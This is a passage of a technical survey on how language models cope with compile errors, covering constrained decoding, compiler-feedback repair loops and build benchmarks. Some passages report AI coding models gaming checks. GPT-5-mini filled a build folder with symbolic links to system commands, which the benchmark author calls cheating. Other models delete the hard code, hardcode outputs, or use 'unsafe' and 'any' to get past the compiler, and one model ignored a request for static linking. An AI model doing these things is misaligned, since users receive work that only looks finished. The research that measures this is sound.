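Mündler and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters: Gemma 2 in three sizes, DeepSeek Coder 33B, CodeLlama 34B and Qwen2.5 32B. All are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The models solved problems from TypeScript versions of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. HumanEval is the set of short function-writing exercises that OpenAI used to score the first Codex, and MBPP is a similar set of basic exercises.

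About 94 per cent of the compile errors were type errors and 6 per cent were syntax errors. When the models wrote functions from descriptions, even a perfect grammar check would have removed 9.0 per cent of compile errors on HumanEval and 4.9 per cent on MBPP. The type check removed 75.3 per cent on HumanEval and 52.1 per cent on MBPP.

The split between syntax and type errors varies by language. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 146 compile failures in Structured Text, a language for industrial controllers, by the first error the compiler reported. Malformed statements, declarations and expressions made up 68 per cent. Incompatible types, undeclared variables and misused interfaces together made up about a third, with incompatible types alone at 14 per cent. Models have probably been trained on far less Structured Text than TypeScript, and they still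 make mistakes in its grammar.

Correctness, meaning the share of programs that passed the benchmark's tests, improved much less than the compile errors did. It rose by 3.5 per cent in relative terms when the models wrote functions from descriptions, and by 5.0 to 5.5 per cent when they translated them from Python. On HumanEval, where each model wrote 636 programs from descriptions, some of the results were:

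| Model | Compile failures, unconstrained | Compile failures, constrained | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 44 | 29.1% | 30.2% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 28 | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 2 | 79.6% | 81.8% |

The strong and the weak models gained little for different reasons. Qwen2.5 32B made few errors that the constraint could fix. Across the two benchmarks, 21 more of its programs compiled, and 15 of those were correct. A weak model that gets a type wrong has often got the problem wrong too. Gemma 2 2B had 99 more programs that compiled, but its scores imply that only about 15 of those were correct.

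Some compile errors remained because the model never finished the program. In one case, the checker blocked CodeLlama 34B from calling `.sort` on a number. The model used `.toString` instead, then kept adding calls to the same line.

### When the checker rejects valid programs

These results depend on the researchers' decision to keep every program that compiled without constraints and use constrained decoding only to replace the failures. They did this to imitate a checker that covers all of TypeScript, but it also meant that their actual checker could not harm programs that already compiled.

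Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, removed this protection. They ran the same checker on every program, with the same six models and two benchmarks, at three temperatures (the temperature sets how much randomness goes into picking tokens). They repeated each setting ten times, which came to about 104,000 programs. Unconstrained decoding gave significantly more correct programs in 22 of the 24 combinations of model, benchmark and temperature, and there was no significant difference in the other two. At temperature 0.1 on HumanEval, they found:

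| Model | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, constrained | Compiled, unconstrained | Compiled, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |

Qwen-2.5-32B's correctness fell by ten points. About seven of these points came from programs that no longer compiled, even though the method is meant to guarantee compilation. Some of these runs hit the limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens, and some crashed the checker. The other three points or so came from programs that compiled but gave wrong results.

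Biagiola and colleagues attribute the damage to the checker's incompleteness. A checker is complete if it never rejects a valid program, and sound if it never accepts an invalid one. This checker is close to sound but far from complete. It rejected 982 (23 per cent) of the 4,231 programs by Gemma-2-2B that the real TypeScript compiler accepted.

One of its gaps is that it rejects calls to functions defined later in the program, which TypeScript allows. In a problem about palindromes, a model without constraints wrote a loop that called `isPalindrome` and defined that function further down. With constraints on, the checker found no function of that name and blocked the call after `is`. The model had to continue with an existing name that starts with those letters, so it wrote `isNaN`, the test for "not a number". It then wrote a helper function that nothing called. The program compiled but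 gave wrong answers. In other runs, the forced `isNaN` caused the model to repeat itself until it reached the limit.

The rescaling step causes this. When a checker blocks a likely and valid token, the model has to continue from text it would hardly ever have generated. The researchers confirmed this by measuring the probability each model assigned to its own programs. For Gemma-2-2B, constrained and unconstrained programs were about equally probable on problems where both methods succeeded, but programs that ran into the limit were extremely improbable.

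The two studies are compatible, because a partial checker can rescue programs that have already failed to compile and still do harm when applied to every program. Using it only on failed programs requires running the compiler first, which also makes the compiler's error message available to the model.

A model can also learn to avoid what the checker rejects. Biagiola and colleagues trained two of the models with group relative policy optimisation, the method described in the previous section, and gave a reward of 1 whenever a program passed the checker, whether or not the program worked. Qwen-2.5-32B's constrained score on HumanEval rose from 72.3 to 77.6 per cent, still below its unconstrained score of 82.0. The gap between the two scores closed for Gemma-2-2B, but mainly because its unconstrained score fell from 35.7 to 32.8 per cent.

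### A complete checker helps small models

To find out what a complete checker would do, the same researchers turned to TOML, a simple format for configuration files made up of lines such as `port = 80`. Its grammar is small enough to enforce in full. They gave three models 100 tasks, ten times each, and counted the files that matched the reference answer exactly. They also tried a version of the grammar with a single change, which forbade the space before the equals sign:

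| Model | Unconstrained | Complete grammar | No space before `=` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

With the complete grammar, constrained decoding helped the smallest model a great deal but didn't help the largest, which already made almost no syntax errors. A grammar that didn't allow an optional space in TOML hurt the largest model the most. The grammar could still express every answer, but nearly all of that model's runs reached the time or token limit. Forbidding comments made no difference. The harm depends on how often a model would have used the forbidden feature, so the number of unsupported features predicts it poorly.

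TOML is a data format with no functions or variables, so this experiment does not show that a complete type checker for a programming language would help as much. Biagiola and colleagues consider a sound and complete checker unrealistic for languages with complex type systems.

### Compile errors in current models' code

The models in these TypeScript experiments date from 2023 and 2024. If newer models rarely made compile errors, there would be little left to prevent. Three studies from 2026 counted the errors in code that models wrote without seeing compiler output. Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Perish or Flourish?*, gave GPT-5, with its reasoning switched off, 721 programming puzzles in four languages. Chen and colleagues set 301 tasks in Structured Text. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, had models translate C libraries into Rust, which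 has unusually strict rules about which part of a program may use or change a value.

| Language | Model | Did not compile |
|---|---|---|
| Java | GPT-5, no reasoning | 4.6% |
| Scala | GPT-5, no reasoning | 9.3% |
| OCaml | GPT-5, no reasoning | 13.7% |
| Haskell | GPT-5, no reasoning | 24.3% |
| Structured Text | GPT-5.5 | 3.3% |
| Structured Text | Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.3% |
| Structured Text | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 30.9% |
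| Rust, from C | GPT 5.3 Codex | 46.1% |
| Rust, from C | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% |
| Rust, from C | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4% |

The Rust figures are high partly because the researchers chose tasks on which compile errors are common. The programs were also long, and longer programs tend to compile less often. Across eight models, Structured Text code compiled 91 per cent of the time when the reference solution had at most 20 lines, and 73 per cent when it had more than 80.

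Models may do worse in Haskell and OCaml partly because their training data contains less of these languages, as Lang and colleagues suggest, but something else must also contribute. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, compile failures fell from 43 to 14 per cent in OCaml but only from 25.5 to 24.3 per cent in Haskell, even though OCaml is hardly the more common language.

Models rarely write valid programs in some deliberately strange languages. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave models 80 problems that the best of them solved completely in Python and JavaScript. They then asked for the same programs in languages such as Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have a meaning, and Shakespeare, in which a program reads like a play. In these two and a third, Unlambda, between 70 and 100 per cent of GPT-5.4's attempts failed before they could run, even with the language's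 documentation in the prompt. Many of the Whitespace programs contained visible characters. Sharma and Chopra blame a lack of training data, but the design of the language must matter too, because only 15 to 20 per cent of attempts in Befunge-98 failed this way, although by their count it has fewer public projects than Whitespace (86 against 125).

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes agents that get around this by writing a program that outputs the one they need. For Whitespace, the method works rather like constrained decoding, because the script can be limited to printing spaces, tabs and line breaks.

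In common languages, wrong answers are now a bigger problem than compile errors. They are the most frequent failure in almost every language in *Multi-LCB* (2026), a multi-language benchmark of programming problems. Compile and type errors are much more frequent in C++, Java, Rust and Go than in Python, partly because Python leaves type errors until run time. Strong agents rarely leave compile errors in finished work. In *RoadmapBench* (2026), where agents upgrade software projects from one version to the next, build errors accounted for 5 of Claude Opus 4.7's 136 failed subtasks (about 4 per cent), compared with 38 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

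### Compiler messages before the program is finished

Rust seems to be the language where constrained decoding would be most useful, but nobody has built a constrained decoder for it. The part of the Rust compiler that checks programs has about 600,000 lines, and a decoder would have to reproduce much of it in a form that works on unfinished code. The decoder would also need the model's probabilities for every possible next token, which the companies behind the leading models do not give to customers. Those companies could run a checker themselves, and some already run one to guarantee that output follows a given JSON format.

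Constrained decoding also works silently and cannot revise earlier code. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues give the example of a Rust function that makes `tag` refer to the first characters of a message, deletes those characters from the message, and then examines `tag`. The right fix is to make `tag` a copy on the line that introduces it, but a constrained decoder would not intervene until two lines later, at the dot after `tag`, where it would force an unnatural continuation. Missing imports are similarly difficult because an import normally belongs at the top of the file, which the model has already written. They are among the most common compile errors in *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), a study of faults in generated code.

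Their alternative, generative compilation, runs the ordinary Rust compiler on unfinished code. A small program takes what the model has written so far, fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type, closes the open brackets and passes the result to the compiler. If the compiler reports an error, the harness interrupts the model and restarts it with the unfinished code and the error message in its prompt. The method is designed never to reject code that could still become valid, and the researchers proved this property for a small Rust-like language. It accepts names that the program has not defined yet, so a call like the one to `isPalindrome` would pass. Some real errors are therefore caught late, but this does little harm because the compiler also checks the finished file.

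They tested seven models on the translation task and on a second task that required recently changed library functions. On average, 65.9 per cent of outputs failed to compile without feedback, 20.7 per cent when the models received error messages after each complete attempt, and 13.1 per cent when they also received them while writing. The early messages helped Kimi K2.7 Code most on the translation task, where its share of correct programs rose from 39.9 to 53.9 per cent. The strongest models benefited far more from receiving the compiler's messages at all than from receiving them early. Claude Opus 4.8's share rose from 32.0 per cent without feedback to 61.0 with messages after each attempt, and to 62.3 with the early ones.

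## Repairing code from compiler error messages

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.3 Codex failed to produce compiling Rust in about half of their translations from C, and the compiler's messages let them fix most of the failures. They did this in a compile-and-fix loop:

1. The model writes a program and the harness compiles it.
2. If the compiler reports no errors, the loop ends in success.
3. If the model has used up a fixed number of attempts, the loop ends in failure.
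4. Otherwise the harness sends the model the faulty code with the error messages, asks for a corrected version, and compiles that.

Because the loop needs no tests, it can run on any program as soon as the model has written it, but success means only that the program compiles.

Practical tools add rules to this outline. *Fixing Rust Compilation Errors using LLMs* (Deligiannis and Mehrotra, 2023) describes RustAssistant, an early repair tool from Microsoft. It works on one error at a time, together with any new errors that its own repairs cause. If an attempt leaves the set of errors unchanged, or the repairs have produced 100 different errors, the tool abandons the repair and restores the earlier code. The model must return only its changes and quote the original lines with their line numbers. The tool rejects a change if the quotation doesn't match the file. When the model returned whole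 revised snippets instead, the success rate fell below 10 per cent.

### When the message points to the wrong line

Suppose a model puts braces around the loop body in `average` and forgets the closing one:

```c
int average(const int *values, int count)
{
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < count; i++) {
        sum += values[i];
    return sum / count;
}
```

GCC reports a single error:

```
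average.c:7:1: error: expected declaration or statement at end of input
```

The missing brace belongs between lines 5 and 6. The parser ignores indentation, so it matches the brace on line 7 with the loop and reaches the end of the file with the function still open. The obvious repair, adding a brace at the end of the file where the message points, makes the program compile but leaves `return` inside the loop, so the function stops after the first mark. For marks of 70, 80 and 90, the program prints 23, which is 70 / 3 rounded down.

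Some messages describe a symptom with several possible causes. In an example from *Unreliable in Practice?*, GPT-4.1-mini used the type `uint32_t` without including the header that defines it. The compiler reports an unknown name, just as it would if the model had misspelt or invented the type. Recent versions of GCC often add a note suggesting the right header. In a large project, a similar message may mean that a library is missing from the machine, which editing the source code will not fix.

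One mistake can also set off many messages. When Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues compiled finished Rust files, the error reports contained 13.8 different errors on average, and some translations from C produced several hundred. The compiler's advice can be wrong too. *An Empirical Study of Rust-Specific Bugs in the rustc Compiler* (2025) classifies 12.6 per cent of the bugs it examined in Rust's compiler as poor suggestions for a fix. That is a share of compiler bugs, not of error messages, so it doesn't show how often a programmer or a model will get a poor suggestion.

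### Sixteen models and a C compiler

Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, measured how much the loop helps in C. They took 699 tasks from RosettaCode, a public collection of programming tasks with solutions in many languages, and kept only tasks whose published C solution compiled. Sixteen open models, with between 135 million and 70 billion parameters, each wrote one program per task without a compiler. In a separate run, each model had up to five attempts per task and received GCC's messages after every failure. Seven of the 16 are shown here:

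| Model | Parameters | Compiled, one attempt | Compiled, up to five attempts with GCC | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 2 | 135 million | 2.9% | 12.7% | 9.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 32.9% | 38.2% | 5.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 4 billion | 18.0% | 97.4% | 79.4 |
| Code Llama | 7 billion | 48.2% | 78.8% | 30.6 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 84.7% | 98.3% | 13.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 30 billion | 62.7% | 95.7% | 33.0 |
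| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 92.0% | 99.9% | 7.9 |

Every model improved, and Llama 3.3 failed on only one task. Of the programs that compiled only after feedback, 67 per cent did so on the second attempt and another 20 per cent on the third. By then, some models had stopped changing their code. Gemma 3 27B, for example, changed an average of 8.9 lines in its first repair and almost none in its last.

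The gain of 79.4 points probably has little to do with error messages. The first answers from Qwen 3 4B shared almost no text with the published solutions, and its second answers shared almost none with its first, changing 338 lines on average. Fixing an error such as a missing semicolon would change far fewer. More likely, many of its first replies contained no usable code, and asking again was enough to get some. Without the two Qwen 3 models, the largest gain is 30.6 points.

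The comparison is also uneven, as Kjellberg and colleagues acknowledge, because the models had five attempts with the compiler and only one without it. Some of the gain must come from the extra attempts. In the contest-problem experiment described earlier, GPT-4o did no better with test results than with the same number of separate attempts, so a comparison with equal attempts could have given quite different results for some models.

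The researchers also sorted the errors, but only on the tasks where access to the compiler had helped most. On those tasks the number of failed programs fell from 948 to 334:

| Fault | Reduction with GCC |
|---|---|
| Undefined reference (in two thirds of cases, no `main` function) | 86.8% |
| Syntax error | 75.5% |
| No code in the reply | 66.5% |
| Code in another language, most often Python | 43.6% |
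| Code not properly marked off from the surrounding text | 35.7% |

These reductions are larger than for a typical task because the researchers selected tasks that had shown improvement. Failures fell by about 42 per cent across all tasks and models, compared with 65 per cent on the selected tasks. The ranking of the faults is still informative. A message about a missing semicolon or function identifies something the model can add. But when GCC receives a Python function, it reports that `def` is an unknown type name, which doesn't indicate that the entire file is in the wrong language. The models also struggled with messages that listed several errors.

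### Whether the repaired programs work

Kjellberg and colleagues conclude that access to the compiler raised compile rates without affecting the meaning of the programs. They base this on how closely the programs resemble the published solutions. Two of their measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count shared pieces of text. A third, CodeBERTScore, compares lists of numbers that a neural network computes for each token. For Llama 3.3, access to the compiler raised ROUGE from 0.413 to 0.416 and CodeBERTScore precision from 0.775 to 0.779.

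None of these measures involves running the program. The two repairs of `average` contain the same tokens and differ only in the position of one brace, but one prints 80 and the other prints 23. The study's version of ROUGE counts single tokens and ignores their order, so it would give both programs the same score.

For most models, repairs did not regularly remove large parts of programs, because that would have lowered the programs' resemblance to the published solutions, and the resemblance scores didn't drop. They did drop for Gemma 3 1B, from 0.268 to 0.217 on ROUGE, and its compile rate also improved least.

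The researchers write that they did not evaluate whether the programs worked, apart from a check by hand on three tasks: listing the files in a folder, and simulating two well-known probability puzzles. With 16 models, that makes 48 programs in each condition:

| Verdict | One attempt | With GCC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 | 16 |
| Partly correct | 10 | 18 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 14 |

The number of incorrect programs fell by 12, but only four more were fully correct. This sample is small, and studies that ran tests give better evidence. *HELIOS* (2026) presents a system for decompilation, the reconstruction of source code from an executable, and tested Gemini 2.0 Flash with and without compiler feedback. The two Rust tasks of Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, described earlier, allow the same comparison for newer models. The last column divides the gain in correct programs by the gain in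 compiling ones:

| Task | Model | Compiled, without → with feedback | Correct, without → with feedback | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decompilation | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.2% → 94.9% | 49.2% → 53.2% | 41% |
| C to Rust | Qwen 3.5 9B | 14.5% → 64.0% | 8.3% → 30.3% | 44% |
| C to Rust | GPT 5.3 Codex | 53.9% → 96.1% | 35.5% → 61.0% | 60% |
| Changed libraries | GPT 5.3 Codex | 35.0% → 86.7% | 35.0% → 75.0% | 77% |
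| Changed libraries | Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.3% → 93.3% | 43.3% → 85.0% | 93% |

Compiler feedback produces more working programs, though how many depends heavily on the task and the model. The ratio is lowest for an older model and a small one, and highest where the main difficulty was an unfamiliar library, which is the kind of problem compiler messages can help with.

Two other results appear to conflict. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, feedback removed 80 per cent of missing-import errors, but only 12.4 per cent of the affected programs then passed all their tests. For undeclared variables, the figures were 76 and 5.3 per cent. In *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026) found that 97.9 per cent of programs that passed the type checker after an agent's repairs also passed their tests.

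The difference lies in the programs before repair. Krishnamurthi and Flatt started with ten working programs and put a single type error into each of 60 copies, so undoing one change restored a working program. Their agent also saw the results of failed tests. In the other study, mostly small or older models had written whole solutions to contest problems, and many were presumably wrong before anyone compiled them. *HELIOS* suggests that fixing a compile error often makes a model reconsider the surrounding logic. That may happen, but it isn't needed to explain the gains in correctness, since the compile error would have been the only fault in some programs.

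### Repairs that remove the difficult part

Suppose someone asks for a program that reads marks from a file and prints their average, and the function that reads the file doesn't compile. A model can remove the error by deleting the function and writing the marks 70, 80 and 90 into the program. The new version compiles, but it prints 80 whatever the file contains. The compiler can't detect this because it doesn't have the user's request.

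Some repair tools could favour deleting faulty code over fixing it. RustAssistant can ask the model for several replies and keep the one that leaves the fewest errors, and deleting a faulty function that nothing else uses is sure to reduce the count. Deligiannis and Mehrotra therefore ran tests or compared the result with the developer's own fix, rather than accepting compilation as proof of a good repair. They point out that code that doesn't compile has no defined behaviour to preserve, so its intended behaviour has to be determined from something outside the code.

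Krishnamurthi and Flatt ran into the same problem. An early version of their experiment gave absurd results, and when they looked at the repairs, they found meaningless edits that had passed every test because no test ran the edited lines. For example, if the type checker requires a number, replacing the whole expression with 42 will pass the check. They extended the tests until each inserted error made at least five tests fail.

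A model can also keep the function but bypass the compiler's checks. *AdaTrans* (2026) reports that models frequently resort to raw pointers or `unsafe` blocks when Rust's compiler rejects their code. Code marked `unsafe` can use memory in ways the compiler doesn't check, which defeats the main purpose of translating C into Rust. RustAssistant's prompt forbids `unsafe` for this reason.

TypeScript code can similarly avoid type errors by using the type `any`, which turns off type checking for a value. Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, compared 545 type-related pull requests (proposed changes to a project) by agents with 269 by people. The agents added `any` 2.16 times per pull request and the people 0.24 times. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents put compiling ahead of type safety. The counts can't establish that motive,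 and they aren't adjusted for the size of a pull request. The agents also used at least twice as many different advanced type features, which suggests that their changes were generally larger or more elaborate. One of the agents, GitHub Copilot, removed `any` more often than it added it.

These studies show that some repairs compile because they remove something the user wanted, but none measured how often this happens.

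### Rust's ownership rules

In Rust, every value has one owner, and other code may borrow it. At any moment, a value can have either any number of borrowers that only read it or a single borrower that may change it. Code that breaks these rules can be hard to repair because the fix often belongs far from the line given in the compiler's error message.

Deligiannis and Mehrotra give an example of a program in which several parts share a table protected by a lock. A function looks up an entry in the table and returns a reference to it. The compiler rejects this because the lock is released when the function ends, so the reference would outlast the lock's protection. GPT-4 made the function return a shared pointer instead, which keeps the entry in memory as long as any part of the program uses it. The program still failed to compile because the table's declaration listed the old entry type.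 GPT-4 changed the declaration, and the program compiled. The accepted answer to the same question on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, also uses a shared pointer.

In 2023, RustAssistant with GPT-4 repaired 74 per cent of 182 real code changes that didn't compile. *SafeTrans* (2025) found that borrowing errors were still common in C-to-Rust translations after ordinary compiler feedback. It also found that models repaired many kinds of error more reliably when the prompt explained the pattern behind the error and gave an example of a fix. The best models now need less help. In C-to-Rust tests by Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, only 7.5 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's outputs still had compile errors after up to 20 rounds of ordinary feedback, and GPT 5.3 Codex did slightly better.

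Rust's ownership rules may also get too much of the blame. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, ownership errors made up 16.7 per cent of Rust compile errors, while type mismatches made up 43.4 per cent. After feedback, 33.6 per cent of the ownership errors remained, as did 33.7 per cent of type mismatches across the study's four languages.

Idris has an even stricter type system, in which a type can state facts about values, such as the length of a list. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 56 Idris exercises. GPT-5 solved 22 without help, 27 with reports of failed tests from the exercise website, and 34 with the Idris reference manual. With compiler messages and test failures over as many as 20 rounds, it solved 54. The comparison is uneven because the website's reports were available for at most five rounds, though they brought no improvement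 after the first. On the hardest exercises, GPT-5 used most of its attempts to fix compile errors and needed only a few more to pass the tests. In the two exercises it never solved, each repair caused new errors elsewhere, including in the code that ran the tests.

### Longer messages and more precise ones

Compiler designers keep error messages short because people skim them. Models can read much longer ones, so Krishnamurthi and Flatt tested whether more detail would help. They used Shplait, a small teaching language whose compiler works out most types by itself. When two types conflict, the compiler can't always tell which expression is wrong. In 21 of the study's 60 faulty programs, the usual short message gave the wrong line, in one case 44 lines from the error.

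An agent tried to repair each program ten times with each of four kinds of feedback. Once a program passed the type checker, the agent also saw any failed tests:

| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5, meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tests only | 33.5% | 92.8% | 62.8% |
| The two conflicting types, mostly without a location | 41.7% | 93.3% | 54.0% |
| The types and where the conflict appeared | 47.8% | 94.2% | 65.8% |
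| The types and all the expressions involved | 52.8% | 95.7% | 69.7% |

More detailed type error messages helped both models, the weaker one far more. Claude Haiku 4.5 had little room to improve because it could often recognise the programs, which were textbook exercises. Even when the researchers replaced every name with two meaningless letters (last column), it sometimes recognised algorithms such as Dijkstra's for shortest paths. Successful repairs nearly always came on the first edit, so the extra detail seems to help by improving the model's first diagnosis. Although more detail helped on average, it made some errors harder to repair. For one error in a binary tree program, the agent with Qwen succeeded ten times out of ten with the short message and only twice with the longest.

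The precision of a compiler's message may matter more than its length. *AI Coding Agents Need Better Compiler Remarks* (Deo, Campanoni and McMichen, 2026) studied the remarks a compiler prints when it can't speed up a loop. These are not error messages, but they also vary in precision. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, had to rewrite loops so that the compiler could speed them up. One vague remark often led the model to break the program's logic while trying to satisfy the compiler. Another mentioned only "unsafe dependent memory operations". Replacing it with remarks that named the two conflicting array accesses, gave their positions and suggested a fix raised the success rate by 35 to 45 percentage points for one common kind of conflict.

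For the missing brace in `average`, a precise message would also report that line 7 closes a loop that began with different indentation. Rust's compiler already gives this kind of hint for unclosed braces. The hint would direct a model to the loop instead of the end of the file.

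## Building an existing project into an executable

The compile-and-fix loop suits a program that a model has just written, because the fault is usually in the program. But an existing project's source code probably worked on its developers' machines, and whoever downloads it has to recreate the conditions it needs to build.

### What a build needs besides the source

One command builds `average`. A larger project may have hundreds of files, so its developers write instructions for a build system, a program that works out which commands to run and in what order. For Make, one of the oldest build systems, the instructions for `average` could be:

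```make
average: main.o average.o
	gcc -o average main.o average.o

main.o: main.c
	gcc -c main.c

average.o: average.c
	gcc -c average.c
```

Each rule gives a file to produce, the files it depends on and the command that produces it. After an edit to `main.c`, Make recompiles that file and links the result with the existing `average.o`. Other build systems generate the rules first. Autotools supplies a script that runs probe programs and then writes the rules for Make, and CMake works from a more general description. *Build-Bench* (Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025) examined 148 C and C++ projects, of which 62 use Make, 60 use CMake, 29 use Autotools and 14 use Microsoft's Visual Studio tools. Some projects offer several of these, and ten have no explicit build system.

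Dependencies cause much of the trouble. Developers who already have a library installed may forget to list it. The name in the code may also differ from the package name. The Python line `import docx` needs the package `python-docx`, but there is a different package named `docx`. Pan, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction*, describe an agent that installed the wrong one. Two libraries can also require incompatible versions of a third. Fixing one missing dependency often reveals another. In an example from Pan and colleagues, installing a Python package fails for lack of a C compiler, the compiler then fails for lack of a system library, and once the tests load, they need a service that nobody has started.

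The compiler's version and the linking method also matter. GCC 14, for example, rejects some old C programs. Dynamic linking relies on shared libraries that the system loads at launch. Static linking copies a library's machine code into the executable, which then runs on machines without the library, but the build needs a static version of every library. Cross-compiling means building on one kind of processor for another. The build can't use the build machine's own libraries, because they contain instructions for the wrong processor, and it usually can't run its probe programs to find out what the target machine offers.

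### CompileBench

*CompileBench* (Grabowski, 2025) tested 19 models on 15 tasks of this kind, using unmodified source code from open-source projects such as curl, which transfers data over the internet, and GNU Coreutils, which provides basic commands such as `ls` and `cp`. Several tasks are variants of the same project. Harbor's *compilebench* page lists at least five for Coreutils, including an old version and a static build.

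Each agent received the source code, a Linux terminal in a container and a description of what to build. It had to identify the build system, find missing libraries and decide whether to change the source. Some agents needed 135 commands and 15 minutes to produce one executable. Automatic checks then tested the result. For curl, they tested whether the file was an executable, reported the same version as the source and could make web requests.

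Nearly all models could build curl with standard settings, and 96 per cent of single attempts succeeded. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the task required a static executable for ARM64, the processor type in current Apple computers and many servers. These figures would fit three attempts at each task by each of the 19 models, with 55 of 57 attempts succeeding on the standard task and 1 of 57 on the ARM64 task.

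Claude Opus 4.1 was the only model to succeed on the harder task. It used 36 commands, which did the following:

1. They downloaded the source code of OpenSSL, which handles encryption, and of brotli, zlib and zstd, which handle compression. Copies already on the machine would have been no help unless they were both static and for ARM64.
2. They cross-compiled each of the four into a static library, an archive of object files from which the linker can copy.
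3. They built curl for ARM64 and linked it with the four archives.

A mistake with any library spoils the result, and the libraries use different build systems. OpenSSL has its own configuration script, for example, while brotli uses CMake. On one task that required a static executable, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a valid ARM64 executable that was not static. On another, it used dynamic linking, and the reason it gave was that static executables were unnecessarily large. So at least some failures occurred because the model disregarded the request, not because it was unable to carry it out.

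More attempts help a great deal. Willison (2025) reported in *CompileBench* that with three attempts per task, Claude Opus 4.1 solved all 15 tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 each solved 14 (93 per cent). CodeSOTA's *CompileBench* page lists the later models Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 87 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 80 per cent. It labels its scores as single-attempt results, but its 100 per cent for Opus 4.1 matches the three-attempt score, so the label may be wrong. The page lists no models from 2026, and the benchmark could show little about them anyway because the top score had already reached 100 per cent in 2025.

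Moving a project to another type of processor can require changes to the project itself. A separate benchmark from AIOps Lab NKU, also named Build-bench, consists of projects that build on one type of processor but fail to build on another. GPT-5 repaired 63 per cent of the failures when projects were moved from Intel and AMD processors to ARM, and 30 per cent in the other direction.

### A folder of working commands that nobody built

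One CompileBench task was to build the 2003 version of GNU Coreutils. GPT-5-mini could not compile it and instead filled the output folder with symbolic links, which are files that only point to other files. Each link pointed to the system's version of the command or, if there was none, to BusyBox, a single program that imitates many commands. Most of the commands would have worked, but the benchmark's checks detected the substitution, which Grabowski describes as cheating. The model's output disclosed the links to the user as a "practical fallback", so it isn't clear that the substitution was meant to deceive.

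Building means turning particular source files into an executable. The folder of links doesn't do this, even though it gives the user working commands and every dynamically linked program also uses code from the system. If the user fixes a bug in the source of `ls` and builds again, the links will behave exactly as before. Changing a message in the source and rebuilding would reveal the difference, because a dynamically linked program would print the new message while the links would still produce the old one.

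Checking the version number usually catches the substitution too, because the system's `ls` is newer, but it would miss the substitution if both were the same release. An agent that patches old source code to make it compile has still built the program, unless the patch removes something the user wanted.

### Projects picked at random

CompileBench used well-known software, which models have probably read a lot about. Zhang and colleagues wanted more typical projects, so they drew 385 at random from C and C++ projects on GitHub with at least 50 stars, the site's measure of popularity. Twelve graduate students spent about 150 hours trying to build them. The benchmark consists of the 148 projects that could be built on Linux, so a score of 100 per cent would mean matching the students. Twelve of the 148 projects have no build instructions, and the instructions for another 39 are outside the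 project, such as on a website.

Earlier tools counted a build as complete if it produced at least one executable or other binary file. But a failed build can pass this test if it leaves intermediate files or builds a bundled library without the main program. The students therefore listed the files that each build should produce. A build is a strict success if it produces all of them and a flexible success if it produces at least one.

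| Method | Any binary file | Flexible success | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHCC, a tool with fixed rules | 30.2% | 13.4% | 10.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one set of commands, no feedback | 64.9% | 39.9% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an agent | 83.1% | 70.9% | 64.1% |
| The same agent, with a search for instructions | 85.2% | 73.0% | 67.6% |

GHCC scores three times as high under the loosest criterion as under the strict one. Even the strict criterion checks only file names, so a copy of the system's `ls` could pass.

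Finding the developers' instructions helped o3-mini, an OpenAI model, more than it helped Claude. o3-mini's strict success rate rose from 48.0 to 63.1 per cent when it searched for the instructions, and to 68.2 per cent when the researchers supplied them. The most common cause of failure was a missing package or a wrong version. Agents also gave up too early, or didn't try a project's second build system after the first had failed. Results varied between runs. The same agent with GPT-4o reached 45.6, 54.7 and 58.8 per cent in three runs, and it made more attempts to fix errors in the better runs.

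CompileAgent, an older agent, had scored 89 per cent on a benchmark of popular projects, but its strict success rate on this benchmark was about 50 per cent. Popular projects tend to have better documentation, and a model may remember how to build them.

### Four criteria for a working environment

A Python project needs no linking of its own, but it needs the right version of Python, its libraries and sometimes a compiler or a database. Preparing these is called environment setup, and researchers use different criteria to judge whether it has succeeded.

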